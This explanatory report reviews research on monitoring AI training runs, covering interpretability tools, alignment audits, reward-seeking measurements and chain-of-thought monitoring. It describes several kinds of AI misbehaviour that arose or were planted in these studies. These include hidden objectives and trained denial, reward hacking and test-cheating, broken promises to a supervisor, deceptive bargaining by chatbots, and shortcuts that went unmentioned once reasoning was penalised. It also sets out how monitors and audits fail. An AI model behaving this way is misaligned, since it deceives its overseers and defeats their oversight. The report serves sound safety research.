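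Stecher and colleagues fitted separate autoencoders at seven points in training, then paired features that were active on the same tokens. Only about 50 features in each model lasted through most of training. In the smaller model, 73% of these were already present at step 1,000 of 143,000, when the loss was still above 5 and the model typically gave the right token a probability of less than 1%. Removing all 51 lasting features from the finished model raised its loss by 0.90. Removing 49 features that were similarly broad but less persistent raised it by 0.57, and removing 52 narrow ones had almost no effect.

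A simple statistical model could use the features' activity at step 1,000, within the first 1% of training, to rank a feature that would last above one that would not about four times out of five. Stecher and colleagues fitted the model using later checkpoints of the same run, which showed them which features had lasted. To use it as a forecast at step 1,000 of a new run, someone would have to assume that the same pattern held there.

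### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching by processing several checkpoints together. It converts their activations on the same token into one shared set of feature strengths, then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations with a separate set of directions. If the length of a feature's direction is near zero at one checkpoint and grows at later ones, the feature does not exist at the first checkpoint and is forming at the later ones.

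In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this to 32 checkpoints from two Pythia models, the larger with 6.9 billion weights. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell fastest, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. Most features began to form only after that. Features that respond to the previous token formed first, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence followed, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

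Ge and colleagues linked some features to a model's ability to make a verb agree with its subject. To choose "are" in "The teachers near the desk are", a model has to match the verb to the plural noun "teachers" rather than the singular noun "desk". The researchers found features for plural nouns that formed early, and features marking the end of a phrase like "near the desk" that formed later. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted this ability.

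Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a flat curve like the one in grokking. Their Pythia model, with a billion weights, went from near chance to above 90% on a grammar test between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Its score then stayed level for the last 98% of the run, which ended at 286 billion tokens. A developer watching only the score would not have seen that the features behind it kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, the model relied partly on detectors for fragments such as "-ans". By 4 billion it had one for plural nouns that refer to people, and by the end it had one for prepositions, which had played almost no part in the test before.

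These methods leave a good deal unexplained. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders account for roughly 78% to 90% of the variation in the activations, depending on their size, and no feature captures the rest. Bayazit and colleagues measured the effect of losing the unexplained part by replacing a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction. This mostly added less than 0.2 to the loss, but about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. An increase of 0.2 cuts the probability of the right token by 18% on average, and 0.35 cuts it by 30%. The unexplained part therefore affects the model's predictions, and it could include what a developer most wants to find.

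Some of the features that the tools find may not be real. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), autoencoders fitted to networks with random weights often score about as well on common measures as those fitted to trained models, so a good score does not prove that a feature represents something the model learned. The same doubt applies to the lasting features in Pythia, about a third of which were already weakly active before the first update. The removal experiments are better evidence, because they show that the finished model depends on those features.

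Both crosscoder studies looked at only a single middle layer, and each added checkpoint requires more memory and computation. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to compare three checkpoints of a model with a billion weights. They also warn that naming features is partly subjective and that features from very early checkpoints are the hardest to interpret, so the tools are less useful for studying the first part of a run.

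### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders are useful in practice. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector, and compared autoencoders with linear probes. A linear probe is a single direction that researchers fit directly to activations from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The probes worked better and took little compute, and the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

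Some interpretability researchers replied that the experiment instead tested whether a detector generalizes better when it relies on a small number of understandable concepts. They saw no strong reason to have ever expected that. They thought the results were useful as evidence about interpretability in general on this kind of task, but criticized the choice of task because interpretability might help more on other tasks.

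To train a probe for harmful intent, someone has to decide that harmful intent matters and collect labelled examples of it. An autoencoder produces a list of features that a researcher can search without knowing what is there, as investigators did in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit. This should give autoencoders an advantage when a developer doesn't know what has gone wrong in a run. But a separate study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods did about as well on open-ended jobs where autoencoders had at first looked promising, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. The study leaves open whether autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

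Neel Nanda, who decoded the modular addition network, now leads the DeepMind team. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had moved away from trying to understand models completely and now prefers work it can check on current models with measurable, safety-related tasks. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

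Barez and colleagues describe a possible routine for using such tools during training. Developers would choose an acceptable range for some internal quantity in advance, then measure it at each checkpoint. If the quantity left that range, they would change the data or the training method, or roll back, and then check that the problem did not return. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this routine separately, but no published system does all of it at scale.

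The closest example comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations, called a persona vector, that corresponds to a trait such as flattery, and measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along it. This movement correlates strongly with changes in the model's behaviour, and adjusting the activations during training can limit how much of the trait the model picks up. However, researchers need a description of the trait before they can build the vector.

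## Anthropic's hidden-objective audit: testing whether investigators can find what a model learned

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. Its researchers trained a model to have such an objective and gave four teams three days to find it. Three teams succeeded. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* and call this kind of investigation an alignment audit.

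### Training a model to please its graders

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its hidden aim was to do whatever reward models score highly. To give it this aim, Marks and colleagues first continued its training on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, so it started adding chocolate to recipes. They also trained it not to admit its aim when asked.

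The other five flaws served as a check, because the model had seen documents about them but had never been rewarded in training for exploiting them. It exploited them too, which is good evidence that it had learned to do whatever the documents described as scoring well with reward models, rather than just 47 separate habits.

### What the four teams could do

The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data. Between them, they searched the data, questioned the model and used sparse autoencoders to examine its internal features.

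These methods work well together. Odd chocolate in a recipe could have many causes. Searching the training documents for chocolate can turn up a text explaining that reward models favour it, and similar texts about other habits point to the common cause. An autoencoder can also help, since a feature that responds to text about reward models is suspicious if it is also active while the model answers a cooking question.

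Questioning such a model directly is less useful, because its developers have trained it to deny the aim. Marks and colleagues found that the model may reveal what it has learned to withhold if an investigator makes it write the user's next message. A chat model normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation, and its training in concealment covers only that side.

The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. This is weak evidence that access helps, because if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was this one. The team also lacked both the data and the weights, so its failure does not show which of the two it needed more.

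*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a separate 2025 auditing game with a similar result. Investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Why a real audit is harder

The teams knew there was something to find, so they had reason to keep looking for the full three days and to take strange answers seriously. A developer auditing an ordinary model has to decide at some point that there is nothing to find. The experiment didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it didn't measure how often good investigators would wrongly conclude that such a model had one.

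The planted aim also left unusually clear traces, because the model's training data included documents that described the flaws in plain English. If a model picks up an aim by trial and error in RL, the training data may not mention it, and a search may find only tasks and scores.

Sheshadri and colleagues have since tested how the method of planting a hidden behaviour affects audits. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, and found that the models trained on documents were easier to audit. They also warn that any deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges on its own, because narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. Marks and colleagues used documents, so their result probably overstates how well the same teams could find a trait nobody had planted.

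The audited model had also finished training, so no run had to be paused. If Meta had paused the training of Llama 3 405B for a three-day audit, 16,384 GPUs would have sat idle for a total of 1.2 million GPU-hours. Developers could instead audit a copy of the checkpoint while training continues, but the findings would then apply to a model that is three days out of date.

Those three days can matter a lot. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, trained models to consult an outside tool that an attacker controls. After this first stage, the attack worked at most 0.2% of the time. At that rate, an auditor who tried 100 suitable prompts would have an 82% chance of never seeing the attack work. The models then went through ordinary RL, with no tampering. Because the tool gave correct answers, consulting it earned higher scores, and the attack's success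 rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of task used in training. A competent audit just before the RL could have missed the problem.

Finally, nobody auditing a real training run knows in advance that there is a particular thing to find. Few people would have thought to test GPT-5.5 for references to goblins, a habit that OpenAI had to correct late.

### Automated auditors

Software can repeat an investigation at every checkpoint, which human teams cannot. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic had AI agents investigate the same hidden-objective model in place of the human teams. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues extended this to 56 models made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some praise the work of Anthropic's researchers but treat everyone else normally. The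 researchers planted each behaviour in the two ways described above, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then named ten behaviours that the target might be hiding. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

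| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
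| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The best tools made the target produce unusual text, without examining its internals. They helped only when a second model prepared the inputs. The investigator never used the tool in two thirds of the runs where it had to write its own passages for the target to continue.

Success rates varied widely between target models. The average across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. In the second group, no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. If aims that emerge during RL resemble those in the second group, the current tools add almost nothing to what investigators can find through chat.

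Interpretability tools had mixed results. In one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for regulation and criticism of government helped the investigator decide what to ask. Having the target continue plain text worked in 15 of 16 runs. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder picked out features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that recognizing the right hypothesis is much easier than coming up with it.

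Extra information could also mislead investigators. Those that read the Petri transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as those without them. Many also pursued ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. The honesty direction made targets confess to faults they did not have.

Running the investigation several times helps less than the average success rate suggests, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. At the average rate of 35.5% per run, five independent runs would find the behaviour 89% of the time. For a behaviour found in only 1 run out of 16, five runs would raise the chance to just 28%. The developer would also have 50 guesses to check, most of them wrong.

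Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark's success rates don't measure false alarms. In Zhang's experiment, only 4.5% of the alarms raised by AI auditors looking for the compromised behaviour were correct, even after repeated improvements to the auditors' instructions. That is about 21 false alarms for every real one. Such an alarm might justify a closer look, but it would not be enough reason on its own to stop an expensive run.

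In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the research group Transluce proposes training a specialist model for this work. It would learn from a large collection of experiments on one other model and then answer questions about that model, such as whether it has a hidden objective. During a training run, the model being studied would keep changing, so someone would have to establish how quickly the specialist model's knowledge goes out of date.

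### One OpenAI run at several stages

A more targeted approach is to choose a trait that training is likely to produce and measure it at successive checkpoints. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is the tendency to do whatever the model expects its grader to reward, which is similar to the aim Anthropic planted, though nobody planted it here. The researchers examined four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that developed the model's abilities and included no safety training.

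Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers act the same way and get the same score. The models act differently only if they predict that the grader's scores will conflict with what the developers want.

The researchers therefore changed the model's expectations by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about what its grader rewards. They could have put the same claims in a prompt, but a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test.

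One set of documents is not enough, however. Suppose they say that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and the model starts using them. It may be following the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. So the documents set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and the researchers train two copies of the model with the preferences reversed:

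grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer them)

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers use the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

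They first tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, it identified the right party for two versions, but showed the one trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. This may be a fault in that model rather than in the measurement, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had been the least successful of the three.

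In the o3 run, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets and uncertain on the other two. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed little. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints just absorb documents better, because they would then have responded more strongly to every party.

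Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but then it could finish its task only by using the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
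|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reversing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it greatly. By this stage of the run, the model already acted much as though the grader rewarded finishing, but a developer who saw only the 9% would have thought the model was honest.

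Reading the model's reasoning would have revealed some of this. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late checkpoint discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but chose actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model aimed its actions at the grader without discussing it.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The size of the model or the amount and variety of its RL could explain the difference. Højmark and colleagues also found large differences between models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had deliberately trained to reward-hack. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b,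 but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### Looking for the grader inside the model

Anthropic has looked for signs of the same trait in its models' activations and published the results in its release reports. Højmark and colleagues summarize two of these reports. For Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of the RL attempts sampled, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

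Linear probes of Claude Fable 5 showed that the model represented easily exploited tasks differently from other tasks, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone because it shows that the model was using the representation to earn reward. The o3 experiment measured whether a model sided with the grader against the developers, which is different from being aware of a grader.

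In these audits interpretability did better than it did in AuditBench, because the investigators already had a hypothesis to test.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

RL can strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. In two attempts it reasons about how the grader will check the answer, and both succeed. Three of the other six succeed. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, which is 0.625. The two attempts that mention the grader are each 0.375 above the average, while the other six are on average 0.125 below it. The update makes reasoning about the grader more likely, although the score measured only success.

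Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for such pressures. Van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, use it to measure how different parts of training make a trait more or less common, and have tested it on several RL set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

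If 100,000 attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can help in 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, it can help in only 100. Working out what the grader wants can help in all 100,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold reduction in the initial probability of reward-seeking.

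When a model learns the wrong lesson from its training tasks, developers normally add tasks on which that lesson fails. This may not help with a model that works out what each grader rewards, because it will score well on the new tasks too. The added variety may even favour such a model.

In the o3 run, the preference for the grader built up gradually, and the early checkpoint already had some of it. Rolling back to that checkpoint would discard most of what the model had learned, and the same training would probably produce the preference again.

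*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training instead of waiting until after release. The full set of coding-style measurements required training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, each on about 20 million tokens of documents. The honesty test needs only two copies, so a developer could repeat it throughout a run.

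## Facebook's negotiating chatbots and Google's Gemini run: what a model's own text reveals

An audit takes days, while developers can read a model's text at any point in a run. But RL can change that text in ways that have little to do with the task. The best-known example became news in the summer of 2017, when newspapers and broadcasters reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots for inventing their own language. The Sun, a British newspaper, asked "Are machines taking over?" and Australia's Seven News called it an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017).

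The reports quoted two bots, Alice and Bob, that were dividing up objects. Alice wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me to me" and Bob answered "i can i i i everything else". The words are English, but a person can't tell who is offering what.

### A reward that counted only the deal

The bots came from a negotiation experiment described in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two bots saw the same five to seven books, hats and balls and had to agree in writing on how to divide them. Each side had its own private values for the objects, which added up to 10 points. If the two sides reported different deals at the end, both scored zero. In one negotiation, between a bot and a person, there were a book, a hat and three balls. The bot valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. The person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The bot held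 out for the book and the hat and scored 10, and the person took the balls and scored 6.

The bots first learned to imitate people, using 5,808 negotiations between paid workers. They wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then used RL, in which a bot negotiated with another bot and the program credited each of its words according to the result:

credit = 0.95ⁿ × (score − average score)

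Here n is the number of words between the word being credited and the end of the conversation. If a bot that usually scores 5 makes a deal worth 8, its last word gets a credit of 3, and a word 20 places earlier gets about 1.1. A positive credit makes the bot more likely to use that word in a similar position.

The reward formula doesn't depend on whether the words make sense. A garbled message that leads to an 8-point deal earns as much credit as an English sentence that does the same. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said "There was no reward to sticking to English language", according to The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*. eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* reports that the bots also received points for efficiency, but the published reward formula has no such term.

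If both bots learn at once, they can drift away from English together. Suppose one bot repeats "to me" several times and happens to get a good deal. RL makes it repeat the phrase more often, and the other bot learns how to respond to the repetition. After enough rounds, the number of repeats could stand for the number of balls, though the repetition in Alice and Bob's exchange may not have encoded even that. Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register that such drift is a very general phenomenon, because agents with a narrow task need only a simple code and have no reason to develop grammar.

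Lewis and colleagues prevented most of the drift by letting only one bot learn. Its partner was a fixed copy of the imitator, which had seen only human conversations and was unlikely to give the learning bot a good deal in response to gibberish. After every four RL updates, they also gave the learning bot one update on the human conversations. The penalty in OpenAI's 2019 experiment served the same purpose by keeping GPT-2 close to ordinary language.

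These measures did not remove the drift completely. The bot typically gave the next word of a human message a probability of 18% before RL and 17% afterwards. Lewis and colleagues note that this may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English. Using a fixed partner also had a drawback. The learning bot averaged 7.1 points to that partner's 4.2, but lost to people with an average of 4.3 points to their 5.0. Bots trained for the reward tended to repeat the same demand, which worked better on the fixed partner than on people, who often walked away.

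More worryingly, some of the bots also learned to deceive in clear English, by pretending to want items they didn't value and then giving them up. One bot valued each of two hats at 5, and the four books and the ball at nothing. It asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books as if conceding something, and got both hats. Nobody had programmed this tactic. A reader looking only for garbled text would have missed it, and would have needed to know the bot's private values to recognize the deception.

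### What Facebook stopped

The paper became public in June, and the alarming headlines appeared at the end of July. In one sentence of the paper, the researchers explain that they fixed one bot's weights because training both had led the bots away from human language. The garbled exchange is not in the paper, but it probably came from the earlier setup, in which both bots were being trained.

A Facebook spokesperson told eWEEK that the researchers stopped the drift because "it wasn't what they set out to investigate". Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) also says that they reprogrammed the bots and did not shut the project down. The Register blames a software bug, but the paper doesn't mention one. The program did what it was rewarded for, and the mistake was leaving English out of the reward. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible"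 in a post quoted by Business Standard.

The press was right that something had stopped. The researchers dropped one way of training the bots because its results were useless to them, not because they feared what the bots might do next, and they continued with another. Developers make changes like this all the time.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The same kind of drift appeared in the reasoning of a single model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek made it by applying RL directly to a base model without first showing it examples of readable reasoning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and the answer were in the proper places. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages, for example English and Chinese in one solution.

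R1-Zero's base model had learned from text in several languages. As in Facebook's experiment, a solution earned the same reward whichever words led to it. But R1-Zero did not have to persuade anyone with its reasoning, so a fixed partner could not have kept it in one language.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek started with several thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the intended language. This was added to the accuracy score. A correct solution, worth 1 point for accuracy, would earn 1.9 points in total if 90% of its words were in the intended language and 1.5 if half were. DeepSeek reported that the language reward slightly reduced the model's performance but made its text easier to read.

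This reward checks only which language each word belongs to, so a solution that leaves out an important step can still get the full score for consistency.

Later models' reasoning is often odd in other ways. Some OpenAI models drop small words such as "the" and "is", which saves space and usually leaves the meaning clear. In excerpts from o3 that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in 2025, words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" recur where their ordinary meanings make little sense. A reader can follow most of the argument but can't be sure of the rest.

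### How much current reasoning reveals

Even imperfect text can be very useful. In 2025 OpenAI had a second model read a coding model's reasoning and actions during RL. The monitor was good at catching attempts to subvert the unit tests, the automatic checks of whether code works. The run produced two reward hacks that affected nearly all its training environments, and the team noticed both during training.

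Later that year, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called such monitoring promising but warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

A model's reasoning can reveal its plans because the model may be unable to solve the problem without writing them down, or may just tend to write them down. Researchers test whether a model needs written reasoning by forbidding it and finding the hardest problems the model can still solve. They also test controllability, which is how well a model can follow an instruction to keep something out of its reasoning. A model that scores high on both tests could do more without leaving a record in its reasoning.

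The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this second ability only with explicit instructions, so the results show that models can leave content out but not how often they do so in normal use.

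The institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

Ordinary progress seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that base models that predict text better can also solve more problems without written reasoning, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. RL and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI says its measures of these two properties are imperfect, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. If so, developers can't keep that reasoning informative just by avoiding mistakes.

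OpenAI's Astra may already use one such design change, "recurrent depth", according to a report relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). The same layers run several times before the model writes a token, so it can do more of its work without producing text. Recurrent depth could explain part of the jump from 6 minutes to 40, but so could a better base model.

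A developer may also learn about such a change late. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its reasoning better than any model current in October 2026, but the test that showed this did not exist when Google released the model. Developers could examine a model's internals instead of its text, but the tools for doing so are far less complete for a large model than for a network that only adds numbers.

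### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also teach a model to leave things out, even if nobody asks it to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small Google run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the details from the full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

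Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the model used words related to hacking. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Together, these percentages suggest that silent shortcuts increased much more than the last two figures show. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as signs of hacking did, the numbers for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training are as follows.

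| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, while those it mentioned at least once fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop in such words must therefore have come from the model using fewer of them per shortcut, for example by mentioning a shortcut once instead of several times. A developer who tracked the words would have concluded that cheating had more than halved, when it had probably grown by a quarter.

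The penalty had this effect because it fell on the mention of a shortcut as well as on the shortcut itself. Suppose that cheating always passes the automatic check and earns 1 point, while an honest attempt passes half the time. A grader deducts 1 point whenever it recognizes cheating. From the model's actions alone, it recognizes cheating 20% of the time. If it also reads the reasoning, it recognizes every case that the model mentions. The average scores are then:

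| Attempt | Grader sees only the actions | Grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the grader sees only actions, mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning doesn't affect the score, so training creates no pressure to hide it. If the grader also reads the reasoning, the model scores best by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. The model can learn to do this without intending to deceive. Some of its many attempts happen to leave the shortcut out of the reasoning, and reinforcement learning makes such attempts more likely because they score higher.

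Such a penalty can look successful at first. If the model mentions nine out of ten shortcuts it takes, cheating earns only 0.08 on average in the right-hand column, far less than honest work. As training makes silent cheating more common, that average rises towards 0.8. OpenAI warned in its 2025 study that directly training the reasoning might improve performance for a while but "can cause a model to hide its intent" (quoted by thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*).

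In this example, a larger penalty based only on actions would work better. With a deduction of 3 points, both kinds of cheating would score 0.4, less than honest work, and the model would gain nothing by changing what it writes. In practice, graders also flag honest work as cheating, and a large penalty would then discourage honest solutions that look unusual. Developers can instead have a separate monitor read the reasoning, keep its findings out of the score, and use them to fix the tasks that allow cheating.

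Google hid the reasoning from the grader and then did a similar run, in which the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. This suggests that the model in the earlier run probably stopped mentioning shortcuts because of the penalty, not just because it became terser as it improved. The evidence comes from a small run, though, and a larger model might respond faster or more slowly. Google gave the result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

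### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had a similar accident before Google did. In RL the grader is often another language model that reads a transcript of the attempt, and the developer has to leave the reasoning out of that transcript. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that it had failed to do this in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said the error was confined to office tasks, tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments.

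Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) lists two previous cases. A different error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to graders, mostly near the end of training. With Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to keep reasoning away from graders.

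Redwood Research guesses that several teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

The arithmetic supports the first estimate. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a person who checks what the grader received in 100 random episodes has a 99.98% chance of finding at least one exposed case. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only 1%. To test more episodes, Redwood Research suggests using a program that changes only the reasoning in a finished attempt and has the grader score it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning must be reaching the grader.

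Redwood Research concluded that the error made it significantly less confident that the model's reasoning would reveal any intent to misbehave. It also noted that Anthropic did not rely much on this reasoning when assessing the model's risks. Redwood mainly criticized Anthropic's process, because a company that repeatedly makes this mistake may make others where they matter more. It does not mention any retraining of the affected models.

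The same article praised OpenAI for apparently having kept graders from seeing its models' reasoning. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the mistake too. It had built a system to detect this automatically, used it to scan past runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning in part of the RL training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

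OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers at Redwood Research, who published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review describes two kinds of evidence that the accident did little damage. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that could not, and a general measure of how well a monitor can understand a model from its reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. As a check, OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

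| Company | Where graders saw the reasoning | Repeated or comparison run | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes, and two earlier models | None mentioned by Redwood Research | None reported by Redwood Research |
| OpenAI | 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and other recent models | GPT-5.4 Instant's training repeated | No clear change in the monitoring measure |
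| Google | One small run | Similar run with the reasoning hidden | Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |

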